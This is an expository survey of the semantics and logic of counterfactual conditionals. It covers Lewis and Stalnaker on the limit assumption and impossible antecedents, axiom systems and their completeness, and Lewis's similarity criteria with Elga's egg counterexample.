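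The same paper raises a metaphysical objection. Suppose 100 indistinguishable, fair, indeterministic coins are never flipped. If conditional excluded middle holds, it seems that they would have landed in a particular sequence, perhaps tails, heads, heads, tails and so on. But the coins are exactly alike, so nothing about them could explain why one would have landed heads and another tails. There would have to be brute facts about how unflipped coins would have landed, which physics leaves out and nobody could discover.

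Stalnaker's indeterminacy avoids brute facts about how the coin would have landed, but it restricts an ordinary piece of reasoning. He accepts that either the coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, but he can't infer that one of those two sentences is true. Lewis can keep the principle that every statement is either true or false, because on his account both sentences are false. Timothy Williamson defended this side of the dispute in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals* (1988), arguing that counterfactuals seem to threaten the principle only if we confuse negating a conditional with negating its consequent.

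Siding with Lewis therefore means dismissing the apparent equivalence of the sentences about students as an illusion, while siding with Stalnaker means accepting either brute facts or gaps in truth value and giving up Lewis's account of "might". The parallels with "should" and "think" make it fairly plausible that the equivalence is an illusion, so Lewis's view seems to have less serious drawbacks.

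### Ever nearer worlds

Lewis also objects to the limit assumption, which says that for every possible antecedent there are some nearest worlds where it is true. Suppose that a line exactly one inch long had been longer than an inch. A world where it is 1.05 inches long seems nearer than one where it is 1.1 inches long, because the line is closer to its actual length. A world where it is 1.025 inches long seems nearer still, and the series never ends, so there seems to be no nearest world where the line is longer than an inch.

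If we checked only the nearest worlds, there would be none to check here, so it would be true that the line would have stretched to the moon. If we insist that there is a nearest world, the line has some definite length there, say 1.1 inches, and we must explain why 1.05 inches would have been a greater departure from the facts. Lewis allowed that there is sometimes an explanation. A difference in one gene might have made someone an inch taller, while a smaller increase might have required changes to many genes. But he saw no reason to expect this in general.

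Lewis's own clause needs no nearest worlds, but it has a surprising consequence. Assume that worlds are nearer the closer the line is to one inch. Then all of these are true:

- If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been longer than an inch.
- If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1.1 inches.
- If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1.01 inches.

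The list continues with 1.001 inches, 1.0001 inches and so on. The claim about 1.01 inches is true because the line is at most 1.005 inches long in every antecedent-world at least as near as one where it is 1.005 inches long. The other claims are true for the same reason. But no line can be longer than an inch and also shorter than every length on the list. So infinitely many counterfactuals with the same antecedent are true, even though their consequents can't all be true in any world where the antecedent is true.

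Pollock (1976) and Hans Herzberger (1979) saw this as a reason to keep the limit assumption. If A □→ C and A □→ D are true, and C and D together entail E, then A □→ E should also be true. Lewis's theory guarantees this for any finite number of premises, because each premise has its own cut-off and we can use the nearest of them for all. With infinitely many premises, there may be no nearest cut-off. The consequents about the line's length jointly entail everything, including that the line stretches to the moon, but the counterfactual "it would have stretched to the moon" is false. Under the limit assumption, all the consequents hold at the nearest worlds, so whatever they entail holds there too.

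Stalnaker replied that a difference in length below some threshold, perhaps a millimetre, usually doesn't make one world less similar to the actual world than another. Worlds where the line is 1.02 inches long are then as similar to the actual world as those where it is 1.001 inches long, and it is no longer true that the line would have been shorter than 1.01 inches. This seems right for ordinary conversation, where hardly anyone would agree that if they were over seven feet tall, they would be over by less than a hair's breadth. Dohrn similarly doubts that we answer the question "How long would it have been?" by looking for the smallest change in length. We are more likely to have no answer.

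The threshold reply does not cover contexts in which every difference counts. In those contexts, Stalnaker held, it is inappropriate to suppose only that the line is longer than an inch, much as it is inappropriate to talk about the shortest line longer than an inch. Eric Swanson (2012) showed that Stalnaker's side does not need this restriction. He extended the supervaluation method to allow endless series of nearer worlds while keeping conditional excluded middle.

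Lewis described a way to restore the limit assumption by adding impossible worlds at the end of such series. In one of these worlds, the line is longer than an inch, but it is false that it is at least 1.1 inches long, false that it is at least 1.01 inches long, and so on. No proof could derive a contradiction from this description, because a proof uses finitely many premises and any finite number of these claims are true together at some possible world. Adding these worlds doesn't change the truth values of counterfactuals at possible worlds. But the inference from infinitely many premises still fails, because the consequents are true together only at an impossible world.

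The correct formulation of the limit assumption also depends on the ranking, as Kaufmann argued in *The Limit Assumption* (2017). If some worlds are incomparable, one series of ever-nearer A-worlds may end in a nearest world while another goes on forever. There is then a nearest A-world, but checking only that world ignores the endless series.

For everyday counterfactuals, it seems to matter little whether we accept the limit assumption. Rejecting it means giving up some inferences from infinitely many premises. Accepting it requires a reason to rule out endless series of ever-closer worlds wherever they might arise, including among infinite runs of a system, where ignoring differences too small to measure may not help.

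### Impossible antecedents

Lewis makes a counterfactual true whenever its antecedent is true at no accessible world. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and some are clearly worth asserting. For example, no mechanical method can tell us which formulas of logic are valid, and none can tell us whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Logicians readily say that if there were a method for the formulas, there would be one for the programs.

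Nobody would say that if there were a method for the formulas, the war would be over by now. But Lewis doubted that we would confidently deny it either, so he was content to call both sentences true. On his view, the remark about the war is pointless to say because its antecedent has nothing to do with its consequent, but that doesn't make it false.

Many philosophers do want to deny such sentences. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, believed that he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians later proved this impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use two sentences about him:

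- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

The sentence about the children seems false and the one about surprise seems true. Huang and Wen add that Lewis's treatment fits badly with proofs by contradiction and metaphysical thought experiments, in which people reason carefully from impossible assumptions and reject some conclusions. A defender of Lewis can reply that a proof by contradiction needs only ordinary entailment, so its usefulness doesn't depend on any counterfactual being false. The Hobbes pair is harder to explain away, because irrelevance would explain why we don't assert the sentence about the children but not why we want to reject it.

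The usual alternative is to add impossible worlds, including ones where Hobbes squares the circle and the sick children stay sick. Daniel Nolan, who developed this approach, proposed that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. The nearest worlds where a possible antecedent is true are then all possible, so ordinary counterfactuals keep their truth values.

Williamson defends Lewis's treatment of counterfactuals with impossible antecedents for its logical strength. On Lewis's theory, if C entails D, then A □→ C implies A □→ D. If the semantics allows impossible worlds, this inference can fail when A is impossible, because C can be true and D false at an impossible world. Lewis's definition of necessity in terms of the counterfactual also fails, because the nearest world where a necessary truth is false may be an impossible world where it is not also true.

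Rohan French offered a partial reconciliation. He translated each counterfactual by adding the proviso that its antecedent is possible, and proved that this translation turns every theorem of the logic Williamson favours into a theorem of the weaker logic. The stronger logic's inferences can therefore still be used when the antecedent is possible, but not when it is impossible.

Huang and Wen try to lose less by distinguishing between impossibilities. Many philosophers hold that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, because having that number is what makes it gold. Still, "gold has atomic number 50" is not a contradiction in logic, and we can reason about it in the normal way. Their selection function therefore has three ranges:

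| Antecedent | Example | Worlds the function may return |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysically possible | This gold ring is in Paris. | metaphysically possible worlds |
| Logically possible only | Gold has atomic number 50. | worlds that obey classical logic |
| Contradictory | It is raining and not raining. | worlds that need not obey classical logic |

In the worlds that break classical logic, the model assigns a truth value directly to every sentence, even complex ones, so A can be true while "A or B" is false. But if the antecedent is logically possible, the classical consequences of whatever would be true would also be true. Suppose gold would still be a metal if it had atomic number 50. Then it would also be a metal or a gas. Truths that are only metaphysically necessary need not hold under the antecedent, which is what we want, since "gold has atomic number 79" is one of them.

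Huang and Wen prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that there is a mechanical test for validity. An extended system requires the function always to return at least one world, so that no counterfactual is true merely because there are no worlds to check. This logic allows the sentence about the sick children to be false, but it doesn't specify which impossible worlds are nearest, so it can't explain why that sentence is false and the one about surprise is true. The basic system also lacks centering, so we can't infer C from A and A □→ C. It would need further conditions to replace Lewis's theory or Stalnaker's.

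Adding impossible worlds also raises a problem for the view that a proposition is a set of possible worlds. On that view, "Hobbes squared the circle" and "there is a largest prime number" express the same proposition, the empty set, so a function that takes propositions as input can't treat them differently. Huang and Wen's function takes sentences instead, which gives up Stalnaker's aim of a theory that also covers creatures without language. We could keep that aim by letting propositions include impossible worlds, but then we would need an account of what those worlds are. Lewis thought it would be very bad to believe in them as he believed in possible worlds, but he saw no harm in treating them as sets of sentences.

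## Which inferences are valid, and can the logic be fully axiomatised?

An inference is valid on a theory of counterfactuals if, in every model the theory allows, its conclusion is true at every world where its premises are true. There are infinitely many models, so logicians cannot check them one by one. They look instead for an axiom system, a list of axioms and rules from which every valid sentence follows. Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's both have one for sentences whose only logical words are "if", "and", "or" and "not". Stalnaker's theory has none for sentences that also contain "every" and "some".

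### Burgess's axioms

Halpern's *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2018) sets out a system that follows one John Burgess published in 1981. The system assumes little about the ordering around each world w. Nearness must be reflexive and transitive, and w must be nearer to itself than any other world is, but two worlds may be incomparable. Halpern works with finitely many worlds, so A □→ C is true at w if C holds at every nearest A-world, meaning every A-world with no other A-world nearer to w.

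| Name | Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A □→ A | If A were so, A would be so. |
| Conjunction | If A □→ C and A □→ D, then A □→ (C and D). | If each of two things would be so, both would be so together. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A □→ B and A □→ C, then (A and B) □→ C. | We may add to a supposition anything that would be so under it anyway. |
| "Or" | If A □→ C and B □→ C, then (A or B) □→ C. | What would be so on either of two suppositions would be so if at least one of them held. |
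| Consistency | It is false that (tautology □→ contradiction). | Supposing something trivial never leads to a contradiction. |
| Centering | If A is true, then A □→ C is true exactly when C is. | A counterfactual with a true antecedent stands or falls with its consequent. |

Every tautology of elementary logic is also an axiom. The system has the usual rule of modus ponens (from A and A ⊃ C, infer C) and two rules for counterfactuals:

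- **Equivalent antecedents:** if the system proves that A and B are equivalent, then A □→ C implies B □→ C.
- **Weaker consequents:** if the system proves C ⊃ D, then A □→ C implies A □→ D.

The rule of weaker consequents applies only to conditionals that the logic proves, not to ones that merely happen to be true. Nobody struck the match, so "I struck the match ⊃ it turned into a frog" is true. If the rule applied to it, "if I had struck the match, I would have struck it" would imply "if I had struck the match, it would have turned into a frog".

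Most of the axioms are easy to check against the semantics. For the "or" axiom, a nearest world where "A or B" holds is either an A-world or a B-world. If it is an A-world, no A-world is nearer, so it is a nearest A-world and C holds there. The same reasoning applies if it is a B-world.

To prove cautious monotonicity, suppose v is a nearest world where A and B both hold, but not a nearest A-world. Then some A-world is nearer than v. Because there are finitely many worlds and nearness is transitive, some nearest A-world u is nearer than v. Since A □→ B is true, B holds at u. But then A and B both hold at a world nearer than v, which contradicts the choice of v. So v is a nearest A-world, and C holds there.

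The consistency axiom follows from centering, because a tautology is true at w and a contradiction is false there. It matters in a related logic that has no centering, the logic of "normally", as in "normally, birds have wings". Halpern points out that the axioms other than centering also suit this word. Centering does not, because A and C can both be true without C normally holding when A does.

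### Three inferences that fail and one that survives

One countermodel is enough to show that an inference is invalid, and the museum model is a countermodel to strengthening, transitivity and contraposition. Its worlds, from nearest to furthest, are w (both guards stay), w1 (only Ida leaves), the tied pair w2 and w3 (only Otto leaves) and w4 (both leave). The thief succeeds only in w3 and w4.

| Inference | Premises, true at w | Conclusion, false at w |
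|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | If Ida had left, the thief would have failed. | If Ida and Otto had both left, the thief would have failed. |
| Transitivity | If Otto had left, Ida would have stayed. If Ida had stayed, Otto would have stayed. | If Otto had left, Otto would have stayed. |
| Contraposition | If at least one guard had left, the thief would have failed. | If the thief had succeeded, neither guard would have left. |

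For transitivity, the nearest worlds where Otto leaves are w2 and w3, and Ida stays in both. She also stays in w, so w is the nearest world where she stays, and Otto stays there too. For contraposition, the nearest world where a guard leaves is w1, where the thief fails. The nearest world where the thief succeeds is w3, where Otto has left his post. Breaking the tie between w2 and w3 changes none of these results, so the three inferences also fail on Stalnaker's theory.

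Cautious monotonicity, a weak form of strengthening the antecedent, remains valid. A weak form of transitivity also remains valid: A □→ B and (A and B) □→ C together entail A □→ C. This rule follows from Burgess's axioms.

1. Assume (A and B) □→ C.
2. Since C implies "B ⊃ C", the rule of weaker consequents gives (A and B) □→ (B ⊃ C).
3. Reflexivity gives (A and not-B) □→ (A and not-B). Since not-B implies "B ⊃ C", we get (A and not-B) □→ (B ⊃ C).
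4. The "or" axiom combines these results: if "A and B" or "A and not-B" were true, B ⊃ C would be true.
5. That antecedent is equivalent to A, so A □→ (B ⊃ C).
6. Assume A □→ B. By conjunction, A □→ (B and (B ⊃ C)).
7. Since B and B ⊃ C together imply C, the rule of weaker consequents gives A □→ C.

This explains why the Hoover inference fails. To conclude that he would be a traitor if he had been born a Russian, we need the premise that he would be a traitor if he had been born a Russian and were a communist, and the original premises do not entail it.

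The conclusion of this proof contains no "or", but step 4 uses the "or" axiom. Donald Nute's popular list of axioms for Lewis's logic omits that axiom, and *On Axiomatization of Lewis' Conditional Logics* (Wen 2019) proves that the axioms on the list do not imply it. Wen's countermodel has four worlds, numbered 0 to 3, and a selection function that satisfies all of Nute's axioms. At world 0, the function returns only world 1 for the proposition {1, 2}, but it returns every member of {1, 3} and every member of {1, 2, 3}. Let A hold at 1 and 2, B at 1 and 3, and C at 1 and 3. Then A □→ C and B □→ C are true at 0, but (A or B) □→ C is false, because the function returns world 2, where C is false.

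No ranking could produce these choices, since world 1 beats world 2 when only those two are available but ties with it when world 3 is added. Wen repaired the list by replacing one of Nute's axioms with the "or" axiom. The "or" axiom does follow from Nute's list for Stalnaker's stronger logic, and Wen guesses that this is why Nute left it out.

### From Burgess's system to VC and C2

Lewis assumed that any two accessible worlds are comparable. Burgess's axioms do not guarantee this, and dropping the assumption affects which inferences are valid. Suppose that Kim stayed at home but takes a holiday in three other worlds. In u she flies to a sunny city abroad. In v she takes the train to a sunny lake in her own country. In x she takes the train to a similar lake just over the border, where it rains. v is nearer than x, but the city holiday is so unlike the lake holidays that u is incomparable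 with both.

The nearest holiday-worlds are u and v. So if Kim had taken a holiday, she would have had sun, and she might have gone abroad. But it is false that if she had taken a holiday abroad, she would have had sun. She goes abroad in u and in x, the rainy lake holiday, and neither world is nearer than the other. If all worlds were comparable, u and v would have to tie. Then u would be nearer than x, because v is, and x would no longer be among the nearest worlds where she goes abroad.

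Comparability therefore adds this axiom, with "might" in Lewis's sense:

- If A □→ C and A ◇→ B, then (A and B) □→ C.

Adding rational monotonicity to Burgess's system gives Lewis's preferred logic, VC. Rational monotonicity lets us strengthen an antecedent with anything that might have been true if the antecedent had been, whereas cautious monotonicity requires something that would have been true. In the museum example, Otto would have stayed if Ida had left, so neither principle lets us add his departure to the antecedent that she left.

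Centering has two parts. Of Lewis's weaker systems, VW keeps only the principle that A □→ C implies A ⊃ C, and V keeps neither part.

Stalnaker's logic, C2, comes from forbidding ties. The axiom for this in Halpern's list is:

- If A □→ (C or D), then A □→ C or A □→ D.

The axiom "if A □→ (C or D), then A □→ C or A □→ D" is equivalent to conditional excluded middle. Reflexivity and the rule of weaker consequents give A □→ (C or not-C), so the axiom gives A □→ C or A □→ not-C. Conversely, suppose that A □→ (C or D) holds but A □→ C does not. Conditional excluded middle gives A □→ not-C, and then conjunction and the rule of weaker consequents give A □→ D.

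The comparability axiom is now derivable. If A ◇→ B is true, then A □→ not-B is false, so conditional excluded middle gives A □→ B, and the axiom follows by cautious monotonicity. Every theorem of VC is therefore a theorem of C2. Whether C2 is too strong depends on how the dispute over ties and untossed coins is resolved.

### Soundness and two kinds of completeness

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. An axiom system is sound if every sentence it proves is valid, and complete if it proves every valid sentence. We can show soundness by checking each axiom and rule, as with cautious monotonicity above. We can show completeness by finding a countermodel for every sentence the system cannot prove. Burgess's system is sound and complete for finite models with the ordering described above. Adding the axiom against ties makes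 it sound and complete for finite models in which w comes first and no two worlds tie.

Halpern cites a result from his earlier work with Nir Friedman that any sentence of this language that is true at some world in some model is also true at some world in a finite model. In a finite model, every possible antecedent has nearest worlds. So the limit assumption does not affect which single sentences are valid, and Lewis concluded that it "is irrelevant to the logical properties of the counterfactual".

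Kocurek, in *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?*, shows that this is misleading, because it matters which version of the limit assumption we adopt. Completeness as defined above is weak completeness. A system is strongly complete if, in addition, whenever a set of premises entails a conclusion, there is a proof of that conclusion from those premises, even if there are infinitely many of them. Kocurek's example uses sentence letters, which we can interpret with Lewis's line. For every whole number n from 1 upwards, assume both of these:

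- The line could have been exactly 1 + 1/n inches long.
- If the line had been either 1 + 1/n or 1 + 1/(n + 1) inches long, it would not have been 1 + 1/n inches long.

Any finite number of these premises can be true together, because they need only a finite series of worlds, with the line closer to one inch in the nearer ones. But they cannot all be true under the limit assumption. Suppose the line is 1 + 1/n inches long in a nearest world where it has one of the listed lengths. That world is also a nearest one among the worlds where the line is 1 + 1/n or 1 + 1/(n + 1) inches long. By the second premise, the line is not 1 + 1/n inches long there, which is a contradiction.

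Since the premises cannot all be true, they entail a contradiction. But a proof uses only finitely many premises, and no finite subset of these leads to a contradiction. A theory with this limit assumption therefore has no strongly complete proof system. This is still true if several worlds can tie for nearest, because the argument does not depend on there being only one.

Stalnaker and his colleague Richmond Thomason could prove strong completeness because their version of the limit assumption covers only antecedents that some sentence expresses. The argument above needs a nearest world for the proposition that the line has one of the listed lengths, and in Kocurek's formal language only an infinitely long disjunction could express that proposition. Kocurek finds both versions of the assumption in Stalnaker's own work and elsewhere in the literature.

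Kocurek doubts that a defender of Stalnaker could accept the version about sentences and reject the version about propositions. The defender would have to explain why endless series of nearer worlds exist but no antecedent ever picks one out, and "if the line had been longer than an inch" seems to pick one out. Stalnaker would probably do better to accept that strong completeness fails. He then keeps the inference from infinitely many consequents, which Lewis has to give up, and C2 still proves every valid sentence.

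### How hard is it to test a sentence?

A sentence is satisfiable if it is true at some world in some model, and valid if its negation is not satisfiable. In *On the Complexity of Conditional Logics*, Friedman and Halpern (1994) showed that the difficulty of deciding whether a sentence is satisfiable depends on how deeply its counterfactuals are nested.

In general, if the depth has a fixed limit, the problem is NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the same problem for propositional logic. Without a limit it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the sentence, and that it is as hard as any problem with that property.

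Friedman and Halpern found exceptions in both directions. If all worlds agree about which worlds are possible (uniformity), the problem is EXPTIME-complete even with a fixed limit on depth, so any program that solves it must take exponential time in the worst case. If all worlds agree about every conditional (absoluteness), the problem is only NP-complete at any depth.

Lewis and Stalnaker can't use absoluteness, which would give each counterfactual the same truth value at all worlds. By centering, "if a tautology were true, C would be true" has the same truth value as C at every world. Absoluteness would therefore give C the same truth value at all worlds, whatever C is.

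### Adding "every" and "some"

First-order logic can describe objects, with formulas such as F(x) for "x won the election", and generalise about them with the quantifiers "every x" and "some x". Stalnaker and Thomason published a logic of counterfactuals with quantifiers in 1970 and proved it complete. But the selection functions in their proof take formulas rather than propositions as input.

This is a problem for Stalnaker's project, partly because he wanted it to cover creatures without language. He and Thomason also hoped to use selection functions to explain laws of nature, and they saw it as an advantage that this would avoid "the embarrassment of unstated or unknown laws". A selection function defined only for formulas loses that advantage.

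In February 2026, Kocurek and colleagues proved that the 1970 logic does not describe proposition-based selection functions. Their proof expresses an endless series of nearer worlds in a single sentence. Applied to an election, the sentence means that there is at least one candidate, that every candidate could have won, and that for every candidate x there is a candidate y such that if x or y had won, x would not have won. By the same reasoning as with the line, this sentence is false at every world if selection functions take propositions and meet Stalnaker's conditions, so its negation is valid.

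Kocurek and colleagues built a model from an ordering, without a selection function, to show that the 1970 logic cannot prove that negation. Its worlds are the negative integers and −∞, and lower integers are nearer to −∞. The candidates are also the negative integers, and candidate n wins at world k if n is at most k, so several can win at once. From −∞, the nearest world where candidate −5 wins is −5. Candidate −6 wins at world −6, which is nearer, and candidate −5 loses there. The same pattern holds for every candidate, so the sentence about the election is true at −∞.

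The difficult part was checking that the theorems of the 1970 logic, especially conditional excluded middle, hold in this model. If C alternated between true and false along an endless series of ever-nearer A-worlds, neither A □→ C nor A □→ not-C would be true. Kocurek and colleagues showed that no formula expresses such a pattern in the model.

The 1970 logic is therefore not the logic of any class of frames, where a frame is a set of worlds and objects with a proposition-based selection function. If a class includes a frame that violates a condition the logic's theorems require, such as uniformity or uniqueness, some theorem fails in that frame. If every frame in the class meets these conditions, the negation of the election sentence is valid in the class but isn't a theorem of the 1970 logic.

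### Writing arithmetic with counterfactuals

This left open whether a better list of axioms would be complete. *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss, August 2026) settled the question by showing that the logic of Stalnaker's frames with quantifiers is not recursively axiomatisable. This means that no sound list of axioms and rules that a computer program could recognise proves every valid sentence.

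The proof starts from the ranking that a selection function generates. It is a well-order, which means that every nonempty set of accessible worlds has a first member, namely the world that the function returns for that set. Counterfactuals can transfer this order from worlds to objects. Consider the formula

(F(x) or F(y)) □→ not-F(y)

for two candidates, Ann and Bob, who could each have won. If Ann or Bob had won, Bob would not have won. This is true exactly when the nearest world where Ann wins is nearer than the nearest world where Bob wins, so we can say that Ann comes before Bob. If the nearest world where Ann wins is the same as the nearest world where Bob wins, they share a place. The places are also well-ordered, because each corresponds to a different world.

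We now add three assumptions that first-order formulas can express:

1. At least one object has a place in the order.
2. Every place has another immediately after it.
3. Every place except the first has another immediately before it.

A well-order that satisfies these assumptions has exactly the structure of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... It has a first place and continues without end, and no place comes after all the natural numbers. If there were such places, there would be a first one, and by assumption 3 it would have an immediate predecessor. That predecessor would be a natural number, so the place right after it would also be a natural number, which is a contradiction.

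First-order axioms cannot single out the well-orders. Any first-order axioms true of the natural numbers are also true of some structures with extra elements after all the numbers. These extra elements include infinite descending sequences, which a well-order cannot contain.

The rest of the proof introduces one three-place predicate for addition and another for multiplication, and adds a few standard axioms for them. For example, adding zero to x gives x, and adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Every sentence of arithmetic then has a translation, and the sentence is true if and only if the conditional "if these axioms hold, so does the translation" is valid in Stalnaker's logic. A program that listed every valid sentence would therefore let us list every truth of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

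The proof needs only one one-place predicate and two three-place predicates. It makes no difference whether the same objects exist at every world. Adding the negation of the election sentence as an axiom doesn't help, and neither do stronger axioms about necessity.

### Is the limit assumption to blame?

Kocurek and colleagues show that the logic stays the same if we delete the limit assumption from Stalnaker's list of conditions, although the assumption looks like the obvious culprit because it supplies the first member of each set of worlds. Without it, a selection function may return nothing for some possible proposition P. But then it cannot return a P-world for any other proposition. Suppose the world it returns for Q is a P-world. Everything returned for P is trivially a Q-world, since nothing is returned, so uniformity requires the function to return the same thing for P and Q. This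 is a contradiction, because it returns a world for Q and nothing for P.

So if the function returns nothing for P, it never returns a P-world for any proposition. We can therefore treat P-worlds as inaccessible without changing the truth value of any counterfactual, and the limit assumption then holds again.

This result is about selection functions, so it does not apply to Lewis's theory, which uses an ordering and a cut-off instead. Lewis's truth clause and the conditions on his ordering refer only to particular worlds, never to arbitrary sets of them, so we can write them all in ordinary first-order logic with worlds as extra objects. That logic has a complete proof system, so a program can list every sentence that is valid on Lewis's theory, including those with quantifiers. This is a benefit of Lewis's rejection of the limit assumption.

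How much the result counts against Stalnaker's semantics depends on what a theory of meaning is for. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning consists in the rules for reasoning with it. Kocurek and colleagues conclude that if those rules must be mechanical, Stalnaker's semantics "overshoots", because no such rules could produce its logic. Philosophers who take meaning to be a relation between words and the world can accept a logic without a complete proof system. Arithmetic also has no complete axiom system, and few people infer that its sentences lack definite meanings.

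No complete list of axioms can exist for Stalnaker's theory with quantifiers, and this is a practical loss. With such a list, we could compare the theory's predictions with ordinary judgements one axiom at a time, and be sure that it had no further commitments.

Kocurek and colleagues suggest looking for an attractive logic that drops some of Stalnaker's conditions, since their proof relies on uniqueness and uniformity. Allowing ties is unlikely to be enough. They note in their February paper that the election sentence stays impossible with ties, as long as selection functions keep a weak form of the limit assumption and a condition corresponding to Lewis's comparability axiom. The order among the candidates would then still have no endless descents, which the proof requires.

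## What makes one possible world nearer than another?

The logic of counterfactuals depends only on the general shape of the ranking of worlds, but the truth of a particular counterfactual depends on which ranking we use. In his 1973 book, Lewis proposed ranking worlds by our ordinary idea of overall similarity. Kit Fine's 1975 review of the book gave a counterexample to this proposal.

Suppose that President Nixon had a working button for launching America's nuclear missiles, and that no nuclear holocaust ever happens in the actual world. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. In one world where he presses it, the missiles launch and civilisation ends. In another, a small electrical fault stops the signal and life goes on much as it actually does. By ordinary standards, the world with the fault is far more like ours, so Lewis's proposal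 makes the counterfactual false.

### Lewis's four criteria

Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that we should look for a similarity ranking that matches our verdicts on the counterfactuals we confidently accept or reject, rather than rely on snap judgements of similarity. He assumed determinism, on which the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every other time.

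Lewis called a violation of our laws a miracle. The miracle breaks the laws of our world, not those of the world where it happens. He compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

| World | What happens | Miracles | Perfect match with our world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Our laws hold throughout, so the past has to differ. | none | none |
| Divergence | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the holocaust follows. | one small | all of history until just before he presses it |
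| Fizzle | The same happens, but a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. | two small | all of history until just before he presses it |
| Cover-up | The signal stops, and further miracles remove every trace of what Nixon did. | one big, or very many small | all of history except a short period around the press |

He ranked worlds by these criteria, in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread, diverse violations of law.
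2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, localised, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The divergence world beats the lawful world on criterion 2. Under determinism, a lawful world that differs from ours at one time differs from it at all times, whereas the divergence world matches ours perfectly until the miracle. The small miracle counts against the divergence world on criterion 3, but criterion 2 ranks higher.

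The fizzle world is Fine's world with the electrical fault. Like the divergence world, it matches ours perfectly only up to the first miracle. Its later history resembles ours but never matches it exactly, because Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, he remembers pressing it, and the wire is slightly warmer. Criterion 4 gives this resemblance little or no weight, and the fizzle world contains an extra miracle, so by criterion 3 it is farther from ours than the divergence world is.

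The cover-up world matches ours perfectly after the button is pressed, but only through a big miracle that removes the fingerprint, the memory, the warmth in the wire and the light already on its way into space. It therefore does worse on criterion 1. The divergence world is the nearest of the four, and a holocaust follows there, so the counterfactual is true.

### Why the past stays as it was

In a backtracking counterfactual, a change at one time implies changes at earlier times. An example is "If Nixon had pressed the button, he would have been given different orders that morning." Lewis thought we normally reject such sentences, and his ranking explains why, since history in the divergence world is exactly like ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button.

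We sometimes do backtrack. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, discusses Frank Jackson's example of a speaker at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. The speaker could reasonably say, "If I had jumped, I would have been killed." Because the speaker is not suicidal, they could also reasonably say, "If I had jumped, it would only have been because there was a safety net." These remarks cannot both be true on the same reading. Lewis's criteria concern the standard reading, on which the jumper dies.

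The criteria don't mention earlier or later times. Lewis did not want a definition to rule out backward causation, so he tried to explain the asymmetry between past and future by the way our world happens to be. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Elga, 2001) explains that his account depends on a claim about miracles. A small miracle is enough to make a world's history diverge from ours, but Lewis thought it takes a big one to make a different history converge with ours.

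Lewis's reason was that events leave many separate traces. When Nixon presses the button, these include a fingerprint, a memory and a warm wire. Lewis held that many sets of such traces would each be enough, given the laws, to determine that he pressed it. A world without the event but with all its traces would therefore need a miracle large enough to produce them.

### The egg that nobody cracked

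Elga argued that this claim about miracles is false. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg is cooked. Elga asks whether a small miracle at 8:05 could produce a world where Gretta never cracked the egg but everything after 8:05 is exactly as in the actual world. To simplify, he assumes Newtonian mechanics, where the position and momentum of every particle fix the state of the world.

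1. Take the actual state at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, and converging vibrations in the pan and waves in the air throw it back into its shell.
2. Running the laws backwards is equivalent to reversing every particle's velocity and running them forwards. So we can ask how easily something could disturb the forward process in which an egg uncooks and jumps.
3. The process is extremely fragile. Of all the microscopic states in which a cooked egg sits in a pan at the same temperature and pressure, only a tiny proportion lead to an egg that jumps. Those states are scattered in minute specks and thin strands, so almost any state close to one of them leads to an egg that just sits there and cools.
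4. Moving a few molecules in the pan can therefore ruin the process. They hit their neighbours at slightly different angles, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the converging waves never form.
5. Now make the corresponding change to the actual state at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg stays in the pan at 8:00 and at every earlier moment until long before, so Gretta never cracked it.

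This world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Under the criteria, we have no reason to rank it below the world where a small miracle before 8:00 stops Gretta from cracking the egg. If the future is much longer than the past, the world with the late miracle may even rank higher on criterion 2.

Lewis wrongly assumed that without the event there would be no traces until a miracle made them. In Elga's world, the traces are already there at 8:05, before the miracle, and they are all misleading. Gretta remembers cracking an egg, but the egg formed long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and slowly un-rotted. Nothing in this history breaks a law of nature, although the particles' motions look incredibly coordinated.

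The argument applies to many processes whose parts interact strongly, such as milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping. It is a serious problem for Lewis's explanation, because his ranking alone can no longer produce the difference between past and future. The simplest repair is to require a match with actual history before the time of the antecedent. That gives the right verdict about Gretta, but it assumes the direction of time that Lewis hoped to explain.

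### Breaking a law or changing the past

Even with a direction of time built in, determinism forces a choice. Dorr presents it as a puzzle about someone who did not blink at a certain moment. All of these claims seem true:

- **Past:** if she had blinked, the distant past would have been just as it was.
- **Laws:** if she had blinked, the actual laws would still have been true.
- **Closure:** if certain things would have been so, then whatever they jointly entail would also have been so.

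Under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail that she did not blink. Past and Laws therefore imply that if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Lewis avoids this conclusion by rejecting Laws, since he holds that a small miracle would have occurred. Dorr rejects Past. In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Jonathan Bennett had earlier considered banning miracles from the nearest worlds, though he later came to doubt the idea.

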